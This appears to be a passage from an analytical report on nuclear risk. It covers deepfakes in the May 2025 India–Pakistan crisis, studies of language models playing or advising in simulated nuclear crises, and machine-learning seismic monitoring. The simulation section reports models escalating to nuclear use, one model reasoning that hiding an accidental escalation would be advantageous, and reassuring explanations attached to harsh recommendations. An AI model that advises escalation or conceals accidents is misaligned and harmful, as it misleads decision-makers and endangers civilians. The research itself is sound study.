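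Uncertainty about the weaknesses could do harm even if nobody exploits them. The US and British governments know more about them than Russia and China, which may not know whether their own systems are affected. Either could suspect that the United States can read its military messages, and in a crisis this could make it doubt that its orders would get through. Publishing the details would remove some of this doubt, but it would also help attackers before defenders had replaced the weak algorithms. The United States would do better to tell other nuclear powers privately which algorithms to abandon, without explaining how to break them. It would lose some chances to spy on them, and they might not believe the advice.

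### What Russia's restraint says about its thresholds

According to Starchak, Spider's Web demonstrated that such attacks will not provoke a nuclear response in a local conventional war. The evidence at least shows that Russia does not automatically treat damage to a warning radar or the loss of several bombers as a reason to use nuclear weapons, even though its doctrine could be read to allow it. Before the war, some Russian planners had apparently relied on the expectation of a nuclear response to protect the bombers.

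But two attacks cannot show that the risk was low. Suppose that every attack of this kind has the same probability q of leading to nuclear use, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance that n attacks all pass without it is:

P(no nuclear use) = (1 − q)ⁿ

With two attacks, this chance falls below 5% only if q is above 78%. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the radar strikes and Spider's Web therefore rule out only risks above that level, which almost nobody believed in. Ten attacks without nuclear use would rule out a risk above 26%, and a hundred would rule out one above 3%, but even a 3% risk would be far too high for most people to accept. Someone who thought the risk was 1% per attack would have expected two attacks to pass without nuclear use 98% of the time, and someone who thought it was 5% would have expected this 90% of the time, so the outcome gives neither of them much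 reason to change their mind.

People who survive a risk also see a biased sample of outcomes. If an attack on a radar had led to a full-scale nuclear war, few people would be left to study it, so anyone who looks back at such attacks will find that they did not cause one, whether the danger was large or small. This bias is weaker for limited nuclear use. If Russia had exploded a single nuclear weapon over Ukraine, plenty of analysts would still be alive to study it, so the lack of such a case is some evidence, though not much, that the danger was small. Soon after the radar strikes, Acton similarly wrote that an uneventful outcome "should not obscure the potential dangers".

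The circumstances also favoured Russian restraint. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons and could not follow up with a disarming strike. Russia kept nearly all of its nuclear forces, and it could retaliate with the conventional missiles it was already firing at Ukraine. If the United States struck the same radar during a war between Russia and NATO, perhaps only the option of conventional retaliation would remain. The war in Ukraine therefore provides little evidence about the case that worries Acton most.

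Russia has also continued to use nuclear-capable weapons as warnings. In January 2026 it fired an Oreshnik, a new missile that can carry nuclear warheads, at western Ukraine. It had used the missile only once before in the war, according to Los Angeles Times' *Ukrainian drone attack in Russia kills 1* (2026). Such warnings may become less convincing each time an attack on Russia's nuclear forces draws no nuclear response. Ukraine or another country may then choose more sensitive targets, and Russia may feel it has to do something more drastic to be believed. Neither side knows where the threshold for nuclear use is, so they could cross it without meaning to.

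Russia could be fairly sure who had attacked it, but Starchak asks how a nuclear power would identify the organiser of a similar attack if nobody claimed responsibility. Cheap drones and AI-assisted hacking allow more governments and groups to carry out such attacks, including some that might want two nuclear powers to blame each other.

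## Faked videos in the India–Pakistan crisis of May 2025

In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days with missiles, drones and artillery. People in both countries spread false videos and images of the fighting, some of them made with AI, and newspapers and television channels repeated several as news. There is no public evidence that a forgery changed a military decision. But the crisis shows how quickly forgeries can spread while two nuclear powers are fighting, and how long it takes to expose them.

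### Four days of fighting

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Pahalgam, a tourist area in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The political scientist Christopher Clary reconstructed what followed in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025). Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir that it described as terrorist infrastructure. Pakistan said it shot down six Indian jets, and Clary finds evidence that it shot down up to four. Over the next two nights Pakistan apparently sent waves of drones into India, and India attacked Pakistani air defence radars.

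On 9 May the US vice president, JD Vance, phoned the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn of a high probability of dramatic escalation. That night Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India for the first time. India hit at least 11 sites, including the Nur Khan air base near Islamabad. The base is just over a mile from the military body that plans Pakistan's nuclear operations, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld.

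At about 7:30 the next morning, Reuters reported that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees decisions on nuclear use. Three hours later the defence minister denied there was any such meeting. That afternoon the two armies agreed on a ceasefire over their hotline, after US Secretary of State Marco Rubio had passed messages between the governments. Fewer than 200 people had died. Clary judges that India and Pakistan did less open nuclear signalling than in many of their earlier crises.

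### The forged admission of lost jets

On 8 May a faked video appeared in which Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, Pakistan's chief military spokesman, seemed to admit the loss of two JF-17 fighter jets, mourn the dead and urge India to choose dialogue. The channel News18 Bangla broadcast part of the video, and the Times of India, The Statesman and the Free Press Journal published articles based on it, according to Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video*. All four later removed or rewrote their reports.

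Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, traced the footage to a real press conference on 27 December 2024, at which the same journalists sat in the same order in the same clothes. The forger had mainly replaced the sound. A detection program rated the audio 99% AI-generated and the footage only 3%. But such programs can disagree. NewsMeter's *Pakistan’s General admits to losing two JF-17 fighter jets?* reports that five of seven audio classifiers flagged the recording with high confidence. The matching footage is therefore better proof than the scores. Another sign of forgery is that the general thanks his audience for following "Operation Sindoor", which is India's name for its attack.

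At least one X user warned on 8 May that the video looked altered, and The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets* (2025) quoted the warning for Pakistani readers. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM published Chatterjee's *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* (2025) at 1:15 pm on 9 May, about 26 hours before the ceasefire. The video also circulated on WhatsApp, where Soch Fact Check (2025) received a copy, so nobody knows how many people saw it.

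Fact-checkers exposed the fake video in about a day, but a leader facing a missile alarm would have only minutes. The video also misrepresented Pakistan's intentions. On 9 May the real military spokesman rejected calls for de-escalation and said India "should take a hit". An Indian official who believed the video would have expected Pakistan to back down when it was in fact about to fire ballistic missiles.

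### AI images and recycled footage

Khan, Raj and Khan (2025) collected 1,200 posts about the fighting. Their study, *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, was written for the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a think tank in Washington. The most viewed AI forgery in the study was an image falsely showing the stadium in Rawalpindi in ruins after Indian strikes. One X post of it received 9.6 million views and 12,700 reposts. When the study came out later that month, the post still had no Community Note, a correction that X's users can attach to a post. Only 73 of the 437 X posts that the researchers examined had one.

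Old or unrelated footage was more common than AI forgeries on both sides. Indian accounts presented footage of the bombing of Gaza as strikes on Pakistan, and footage of a plane crash in Philadelphia as an attack on Karachi's port. Pakistani accounts presented an old video from Indonesia as an attack on an Indian army base. A flight simulator clip that supposedly showed Pakistani jets being shot down received 2.2 million views.

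These falsehoods did not need AI, so the crisis would have been full of them anyway. The study cannot show what share of all falsehoods involved AI, because it sampled stories that fact-checkers had already identified and could have missed forgeries good enough to fool them. AI also lets a forger make a particular general appear to comment on this week's battle, which old footage rarely allows. This matters for nuclear risk because governments often convey nuclear threats and reassurances through their leaders' statements.

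The falsehood most directly about nuclear weapons apparently relied on methods older than AI. Around midnight on 12 May, several prominent Indian accounts published nearly identical posts claiming that a radiation leak had caused a medical emergency in Pakistan. They used hospital photographs from the COVID-19 pandemic, and one account added a fabricated government letter. Similar claims fed a rumour that India had bombed a nuclear weapons store in the Kirana Hills. The Indian Air Force denied the strike, and Clary found minimal evidence for it.

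By then the ceasefire was two days old. The rumour would have been more dangerous on the night of 9 May, because India was bombing an air base close to Pakistan's nuclear planners. Pakistan's commanders, unlike the public and foreign governments, could have inspected the site.

### Could a forgery deceive a leader?

No public evidence shows that an AI forgery deceived anyone with authority over nuclear weapons in May 2025. Politicians did repeat other falsehoods. Kiren Rijiju, an Indian government minister, shared a post that used a picture of a 2023 naval drill to claim that India had attacked Karachi's port. After the crisis, a former caretaker information minister of Pakistan shared an altered clip in which India's army chief seemed to admit losing six jets, according to Soch Fact Check.

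False reports about Karachi may also have alarmed Pakistan's armed forces. An Indian journalist whom Clary cites reported that in a call between the two armies on the morning of 10 May, Pakistan raised fears of an imminent attack on the port. Stories of attacks on Karachi had been circulating since at least 8 May. But the Indian warships manoeuvring in the western Indian Ocean were reason enough for Pakistan to worry.

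Leaders have better sources than social media, and they used them in this crisis. When Rubio told India's foreign minister that Pakistan would accept a ceasefire, the minister reportedly insisted that any proposal come through the military hotline. Requiring the hotline would also protect against a caller using a cloned voice. Impostors have already cloned Rubio's voice, according to the Lowy Institute's *Deepfakes and nuclear weapons*. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) says that past crises ended partly because each side trusted the other not to force it into a humiliating defeat or nuclear escalation.

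These safeguards take time. India's director-general of military operations did not answer when his Pakistani counterpart first called at 9:15 am on 10 May, and the two did not speak until 1:15 pm. Other channels therefore work well against a forgery that leaders have a day to investigate, but less well against one that arrives with a false missile alarm and seems to confirm it.

A government may also forge evidence to justify something it wants to do. In October 2022, Russia was preparing to withdraw 20,000 to 30,000 troops from part of southern Ukraine. Drollette (2026), in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, summarises the researcher Polina Sinovets's argument that President Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation at that time to accuse Ukraine of planning to detonate a "dirty bomb". She thinks he wanted to intimidate Ukraine and its allies, and to justify in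 advance a possible Russian nuclear strike.

Something similar may have happened on 10 May 2025, without AI. At about 1:45 am, Pakistan's spokesman alleged that India had fired six missiles that landed on Indian territory. Clary found no evidence of this. He suggests Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for firing its own ballistic missiles, or may have misread signs of a coming Indian attack.

### Public pressure on governments

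Forgeries can also affect leaders through public opinion. In the India–Pakistan crisis of 2019, leaders felt they had to manage public expectations that social media had helped to shape, according to the European Leadership Network. In 2025, Indian channels falsely reported that Pakistan's army chief was under arrest and that Indian forces had taken Islamabad. One Indian account with more than 460,000 followers told people to spread any news that damaged Pakistan, "true or false".

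Arab News' *No truce in India-Pakistan disinformation war* reports that India's government ordered X to block more than 8,000 accounts and that its fact-checking unit rebutted more than 60 claims, many of them about supposed Pakistani victories. A government's fact-checkers have less reason to correct false stories of their own side's victories.

This evidence shows that the public was excited, but not that public excitement led either government to escalate. Both governments stopped fighting on 10 May. False reports of victory may even have helped them stop, because a government can do so more easily if its citizens think it has won. In a longer war, such reports could make stopping harder, since people who believe the enemy is collapsing may demand that the army keep fighting until the enemy is defeated.

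An official denial caused the clearest case of public misunderstanding. Pakistan's military denied sending drones into India on the night of 7 May, so Pakistanis saw India's strikes the next morning as fresh aggression rather than a response. Some members of the elite complained privately that their government should already have hit back.

### Open-source intelligence and doubts about true messages

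Journalists, researchers and intelligence agencies learn much about a war from what people post online. Forgeries contaminated this material, and established newspapers reported Chaudhry's faked admission as fact. Clary calls the problems with the data extraordinary. But there is no public evidence that an intelligence agency accepted a forgery, and open sources also helped to establish the truth. The Washington Post identified three crash sites in India from images, and commercial satellite images confirmed strikes on most of the air bases that India said it had hit. The risk may grow if analysts ask chatbots to summarise such posts, because chatbots can add errors, as in the report on the Chinese ship.

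Forgeries also make genuine evidence less convincing. Suppose that a rumoured event has a 10% chance of being real, and that a video of it would appear 90% of the time if it were. Let f be the probability that an equally convincing fake would appear if the event had not happened. The chance that the event is real, once a video has appeared, is:

P(real | video) = 0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × f)

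The chance is about 91% if f is 1%, and about 17% if f is 50%. People who do not realise how common fakes have become will still be 91% confident and will often be wrong, while those who do will also doubt genuine videos.

Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, argues that fake videos could raise doubts about whether a nuclear power's leaders are consistent and rational, which would weaken deterrence by making their threats less credible. The 2025 crisis provides no clear example of people dismissing a true message as fake. On 31 May General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff, admitted that India had lost jets, and Pakistani outlets reported it. Other admissions were later faked. Dawn's *Viral video does not show Indian Army chief admitting to losing 4* (2025) exposed a doctored video of Chauhan, partly by noting that Pakistani outlets had not reported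 the supposed statement. In August someone faked an admission by India's air chief that six jets and a drone were lost. India's government fact-checkers had exposed it by 11 August, according to The Week's *Did India lose 6 jets and a Heron UAV during Operation Sindoor?* (2025).

The contradictory statements about the National Command Authority show when a fake would be hardest to detect. For three hours on 10 May, people outside Pakistan's government had reason to think its nuclear decision-makers were about to meet. A forged announcement of the meeting's outcome would have seemed plausible, and foreign governments could have disproved it only through private contacts or secret intelligence.

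### An influence campaign against a nuclear force

In Avin and Amadae's scenario, country A uses machine learning to influence the people who run or fund country B's nuclear forces. It chooses its targets individually and tries to make B less ready, or less willing, to use nuclear weapons. The forgers of May 2025 instead addressed a mass audience during a crisis, and many wanted to provoke or demoralise the enemy.

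Before testing messages on these people, country A works out where they get their information and which of their beliefs an outsider could change. It might offer potential recruits other jobs. Avin and Amadae also expected forged videos to work best on people already inclined to believe them. The Chaudhry video fits this, because its claim of an Indian success was aimed at Indian audiences.

Nobody has publicly reported such a campaign against Indian or Pakistani nuclear personnel in 2025. But large influence campaigns do not need generative AI. *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, describes a network that the research group EU DisinfoLab had earlier reported uncovering. The network included more than 265 fake media outlets that portrayed Pakistan as a sponsor of terrorism, and it aimed at international opinion,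 not at nuclear staff. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* points out that language models require far less expertise, so they could let smaller groups attempt something similar.

A campaign that made officers more sceptical of ambiguous warnings might reduce the risk of a mistaken launch, since scepticism helped Petrov in 1983. But it could also drive away the skilled people who keep warning and safety systems working.

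For nuclear personnel, Avin and Amadae recommend competitive careers, training, simulated influence attacks and rules that protect staff at home as well as at work. For the wider public, they suggest education, cooperation with the media and monitoring that could use machine learning. Monitoring is the hardest to justify, because the messages about nuclear accidents and the cost of the arsenal in their scenario can be true and are part of ordinary political debate. Pakistan has already cited national security to block websites and discredit dissidents. Exposing a message's foreign sponsor would harm political debate less than suppressing the message.

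## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In a crisis, an officer might ask a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, what an adversary will do next or which responses to present to the president. The answer could make a nuclear launch more or less likely, even if the officer asked days before anyone considered one. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) distinguishes three military uses of language models: advising people, proposing actions that the models cannot carry out, and acting alone. In the first two, a person still decides, but the model affects which options that person considers.

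Researchers cannot test such advice in a real nuclear crisis, so they put models into simulated ones. These simulations can show whether a model tends to favour escalation and how easily its answers change. They provide much less evidence about what leaders would do with the answers.

### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear weapons and better technology, and the other had a larger army.

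On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced what it intended to do and chose its actual move, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

The models chose from 30 actions, which Payne adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the cold war strategist Herman Kahn. Each action had a number that the models did not see. Complete surrender was −95, a return to pre-crisis positions was 0 and all-out conventional war was 100. Announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration was 125, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target was 450, a threat to destroy major cities was 850 and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population was 1,000.

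| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins in 12 games against other models | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Reached tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached strategic nuclear threats (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

When a model played against itself, the percentages count each side separately. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because simulated accidents escalated a less extreme choice. Claude often threatened cities but never attacked them.

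No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder. The mildest choice was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of all actions. Nuclear moves seldom made an opponent back down. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons, but the 25% figure in Payne's paper also covers signals and threats. For actual nuclear use, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% in another.

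### What the 95% and 86% figures count

Press accounts disagree about what the study's best-known figure, 95%, measures. The King's College London press release says the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reports that they launched nuclear strikes in 95%, and a few lines later that 95% of games involved "nuclear signalling".

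In 20 of the 21 games in Payne's paper, both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in the same number of games. The one game without tactical use was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns. Tactical nuclear weapons were therefore used in 95% of games, but it is incorrect to say that 95% ended in all-out nuclear war.

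Payne also reports that unintended escalation occurred in 86% of games, but this figure mostly reflects the game's rules. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, including mere signalling, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. In a game with 20 such actions and a 10% risk for each, the probability of at least one accident would be 88%, whatever the models were like.

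Only the side that had one of these accidents knew it was accidental, and it could tell its opponent. Claude sometimes reasoned that keeping quiet had an advantage, because the accident would make a later, deliberate escalation look like part of a plan. In a real crisis, advice to hide an accident could be as dangerous as advice to escalate.

### The effect of deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at the deadline won. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models and used nuclear weapons in only one. With a deadline, it won six of eight and used nuclear weapons in all eight. If deadlines made no difference, chance would produce such an uneven split in nuclear use only about 2% of the time.

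Claude did the reverse, winning all six games without a deadline but only two of six with one. In one defeat, Claude was close to victory and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

The games with deadlines also had more frightening stories. In one, each leader faced an enemy that might launch a nuclear attack within hours, and failing to act first meant "certain destruction". In another, leaders had to consider all options when the alternative was national annihilation. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's. But he notes that in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even when told that an attack was imminent, which supports his view that the deadline mattered.

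Either explanation is a problem for anyone testing a model as an adviser. Officers are likely to describe a real crisis as urgent and threatening, so a model that appears to give cautious advice when they test it in calm conditions may not do so in a crisis.

### How the rules rewarded escalation

In Payne's game, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of five points won the game, and civilian deaths did not count toward the score. A threat to destroy cities counted in full only if one side had already used a nuclear weapon, so a player who wanted to make such threats had a reason to use one first. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, and the game ended in mutual destruction if both launched all-out attacks on the same turn.

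The models received the results of earlier turns but not the numbers on the ladder. The instructions also discouraged concessions. In one scenario, for example, allies would defect if the leader looked weak. The lack of concessions is therefore poor evidence that a model would advise a real government never to make one.

The differences between the models are better evidence, because all three played by the same rules. These comparisons are still imperfect, since Gemini played more of its games with deadlines than Claude did. Payne warns that 21 games are too few to establish all of his findings, and AI companies have since released newer models that may behave differently.

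### Earlier games and attempts to repeat them

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to this problem. In each game, one language model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Every day, each country chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in a neutral scenario, one that began with an invasion and one that began with a cyberattack.

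All five models showed some escalation, and it was hard to predict. Most escalated even in the neutral scenario. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention that this was a simulation, although naming the countries after colours may have revealed this.

Rivera and colleagues let the models act alone but thought governments were more likely to use them as advisers. They warned that people might come to follow a model's advice with so little thought that the model would in effect be making the decisions.

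Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. When they prompted the model to consider ways to de-escalate before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57%, and the number of nuclear actions fell from about six in ten games to none. Making the model's output less random reduced the score by up to 48%.

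Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They show that a user with no technical training can make a model much less aggressive with fewer than 50 extra words, but another user could probably make it more aggressive just as easily. The experiment also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a model that gave in to every threat would have scored very well.

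*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) also found little escalation. Models could choose to escalate in three international disputes, and they did so only once in more than 700 decisions. Payne suggested that the language of diplomacy and crisis made the models behave like responsible statesmen, and he called earlier warnings about escalation overly simplistic. In his later tournament, models frequently used nuclear weapons despite the same kind of language.

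### GPT-5.2 in three tests

Two studies from August 2026 asked models to advise a country rather than lead it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. Half of the scenarios were about escalation. The models advised real countries and chose from a fixed list of options, and the researchers asked every question five times. The study came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and Scale AI, a company that has worked on military decision systems for the US government.

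In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single move in a board game. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, the enemy could not retaliate, and a launch guaranteed victory. The instructions did not mention civilians but did tell the model that its leaders expected it to win.

Both studies included GPT-5.2, so its results can be compared with those from Payne's tournament:

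| Study | GPT-5.2's role | What counted as success | How often it used or recommended nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser to a real country | Nothing, since no answer was correct | Under 0.01% of answers |
| Payne | Leader of a fictional country | Gaining territory | 64% of games, and all games with a deadline |
| Touchent | Adviser in a board game | Winning, which a launch guaranteed | 93–100% of runs |

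These rates are not directly comparable, because each game in Payne's tournament involved many decisions, while the other tests asked for one at a time. But the gap is far too large for that difference to explain fully. How researchers set up a test can matter more than which model they test, so none of these percentages measures GPT-5.2's general willingness to use nuclear weapons.

Jensen and colleagues' test most closely resembles real advice. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended threatening nuclear use much more often, in 8–22% of these answers depending on the model. In one scenario, after Chinese conventional strikes had destroyed half of the US nuclear arsenal, Gemini recommended threatening nuclear use if the attacks continued. That may not be unusually aggressive, since the United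 States threatened in 2018 to consider a nuclear response to attacks on its warning satellites.

### Changes in wording and repeated questions

An adviser that gives different answers to the same question is hard to rely on, even if most of the answers are sensible. Jensen and colleagues asked a model each question about escalation five times. It gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions, and for 24% it recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs but not in others. Two officers who asked the same question could therefore get very different advice without knowing it.

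The models' recommendations also varied by country. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because some of the difference may be an appropriate reflection of the countries' different nuclear policies. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the idea of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect, clearly increasing nuclear recommendations for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

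Touchent found that the language of the question could matter much more. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning the board game, it launched in 40% of runs in English and never in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral costs that weren't in the instructions. When the question was in English, telling the model to write out its reasoning in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese resulted in a rate of 37%. Each figure comes from only 30 runs. GPT-5.2 and four other models launched in most runs in every language.

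A military that bought a model as an adviser would therefore have to test it with the exact instructions, documents and language its staff would use. Results for the same model in a different system could be misleading.

### Comparisons with human players

High rates of escalation would be less worrying if people escalated as often in the same games. The studies by Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues had no human players, so their results cannot show whether a model is more aggressive than the officials it would advise.

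In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. Payne's summary is that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Touchent quotes weaker wording from the study itself, which says that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and depend on the scenario.

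*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with students at American universities. The students had played four training simulations, three about international tensions and one about a wildfire. In each round, a group chose one economic, one security and one political action, with three to six options for each. The researchers gave the models the same briefings and options.

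In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students in 25–54% of cases. In the second round of the three international simulations, they did so in only 16–33%. Random choices from three to six options would match about 17–33% of the time, so the models matched the students' second-round decisions little better than chance. Students and models both chose more severe actions in the second round, and Claude and Gemini increased the severity most.

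The models' explanations nevertheless emphasised stability, cooperation and reducing risk. A leader who skimmed them might think a harsh recommendation was more cautious than it was. But disagreeing with the students does not make a model's choice wrong. Each country had only one group of students, and a second group might also have disagreed with the first.

### Testing people who have a model's help

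A government needs to know whether its officials make better or worse decisions with a model than without one. A model that recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of its answers could do less harm than one with a much lower rate, if officials recognise and reject the first model's bad answers but trust the second completely. Payne's study did not examine how models affect officials' decisions, as Computer Weekly notes, and Jensen and colleagues leave the question for future research.

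Research on logic questions, like the experiments on aircraft identification and medical diagnosis, gives some idea of what might happen. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test, and a language model's help made them 10% more accurate. But when the researchers arranged for the model to be wrong half the time, people who used it were 4% less accurate than the model alone. The paper cites other research which found that explanations lead people to overestimate a language model's accuracy, while information about how uncertain a prediction is helps them decide.

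Unlike a logic question, a nuclear crisis may have no correct answer. A more relevant experiment would randomly assign experienced officers to handle the same simulated crisis alone, with a human adviser or with a model. Some of the model's answers would contain planted errors. The researchers would record what the officers chose, how long they took, which alternatives they considered and whether they noticed the errors.

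Such an experiment would need many participants. Suppose that 10% of officers working alone would threaten to use nuclear weapons. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20% among officers advised by a model, researchers would need about 200 officers in each group. Detecting an effect on nuclear use in the simulation would take far more, because use would presumably be much rarer than threats. The officers would know that nobody could die, so they would not feel the fear that leaders feel in a real crisis. But the experiment would measure how advice affects human decisions, which a game between two models cannot do.

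### How a model could slow a crisis

Models may also help officials see a way out of a crisis. Jensen and colleagues repeated some of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra option and asked models that chose it what they would do instead. The models rejected the listed options in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control. Their proposals often combined options or added conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. All 14 arms control proposals were for conditional cooperation. Only one of the 40 alternatives proposed across all topics included a nuclear element.

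A model might also point out a weakness in the intelligence that a staff officer had missed. In Payne's scenario about an imminent nuclear attack, the briefing claimed high confidence that the enemy was preparing to strike, but a separate profile rated the country's own intelligence as only moderate, with significant gaps. In its game against Gemini, Claude cited the lower rating and warned that acting on faulty intelligence could start the war it was trying to prevent. Claude began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions.

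The models did not always act on their own warnings. In another game, Claude identified that both sides were in a dangerous spiral but still chose several tactical nuclear strikes to avoid looking weak. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs might be hiding preparations for a real attack, but still predicted that GPT-5.2 would only make a threat. In both cases, the analysis would have been more useful to a human leader than the choice or forecast.

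This suggests asking a model for missing options, other explanations of the evidence and objections to the current plan, without asking it to recommend an action. Officials could word the same question in several ways to see whether the answers changed. Using a model this way would slow a crisis only if officials spent the time it saved on such checks instead of deciding sooner.

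## Machine learning in the monitoring of nuclear tests

Machine learning can also help governments check whether a rival is secretly testing nuclear weapons. The network that monitors for tests plays no part in launching weapons or warning of an attack. If the network works well, governments have less reason to suspect each other of developing better weapons in secret, and less reason to resume testing themselves.

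The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It is not in force because it lacks ratification by nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it. These include the United States, China and Russia, which has withdrawn its ratification. A preparatory commission in Vienna, usually called the CTBTO after the organisation it is meant to become, already runs a network of stations that monitor for nuclear explosions. By the end of 2025 it had certified 293 of the 321 planned stations, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Some stations measure vibrations in the ground, some detect sound in the oceans, some detect very low-pitched sound in the air, and the rest collect radioactive particles and gases.

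### From vibrations to a list of events

Software at the data centre in Vienna first examines each seismic station's signal separately. It compares the signal's average strength over a short period with its average over a longer one, and records an "arrival" when the ratio passes a threshold. It then identifies which arrivals at different stations came from the same event, and uses them to work out where and when the event happened.

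The second step is difficult because as many as 90% of arrivals are false and nobody knows exactly how fast waves travel between any two points on Earth. One event can also produce many arrivals, because compression waves, slower shear waves and echoes from deep layers reach a station at different times. In 2013 the older software, Global Association, missed nearly a third of the events in the size range of interest, and about half of the events it reported were not real. Analysts corrected its list by hand.

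After detecting an event, analysts must still determine its cause. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions and produces mainly compression waves, while an earthquake, in which rock slips along a fault, produces stronger shear waves. Analysts can usually tell the two apart when the event is large and many stations recorded it. A small event may stand out from the noise at only a few stations, and the rock along the way may weaken one kind of wave more than the other. Mine blasts are even harder to rule out because they are also explosions, although mines often fire their charges in sequence, which spreads out the signal. Small events are also far more common, with about ten times as many earthquakes for each one-unit drop in magnitude.

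### How NET-VISA finds events

In 2013 Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth, in *NET-VISA*, described a program that treats the second step as a problem in probability. If X is a possible set of events and Y is the set of arrivals that the stations recorded, Bayes' rule gives:

P(X | Y) ∝ P(X) × P(Y | X)

NET-VISA looks for the set of events that makes the right-hand side as large as possible.

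The first term, P(X), describes what usually happens on Earth. It assumes about 4.6 events an hour, most of them small and near the sites of past earthquakes. The program spreads 0.1% of the probability for an event's location evenly over the globe, so that it doesn't rule out an explosion in a region with few past earthquakes.

The second term, P(Y | X), describes what the stations would record if those events had happened. For each station and type of wave, the program learns from the analysts' past lists how likely the station is to detect an event of a given size, depth and distance. It also learns how far arrival times and directions tend to differ from predictions, and how often each station records false arrivals. Unlike the older software, it counts the lack of a detection as evidence, so a supposed event becomes less probable if a sensitive station close to it recorded nothing.

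There are too many possible sets of events to try them all, so the program improves its explanation step by step:

1. It starts by treating every new arrival as noise or as the tail of an earlier wave.
2. It calculates where an event would have to be to cause each arrival, and proposes events near those places.
3. It assigns each arrival to the event that explains it best, then tries 100 random changes to each event's place, time, depth and size and keeps the best. It repeats this step many times.
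4. It deletes any event if the arrivals are more probable without it.

### Comparison with the older software

Arora and colleagues trained NET-VISA on two and a half months of data from 2009 and tested it on a separate week, in which analysts had identified 832 events.

| Magnitude | Events | Found by the older software | Found by NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 36 | 50.0% | 88.9% |
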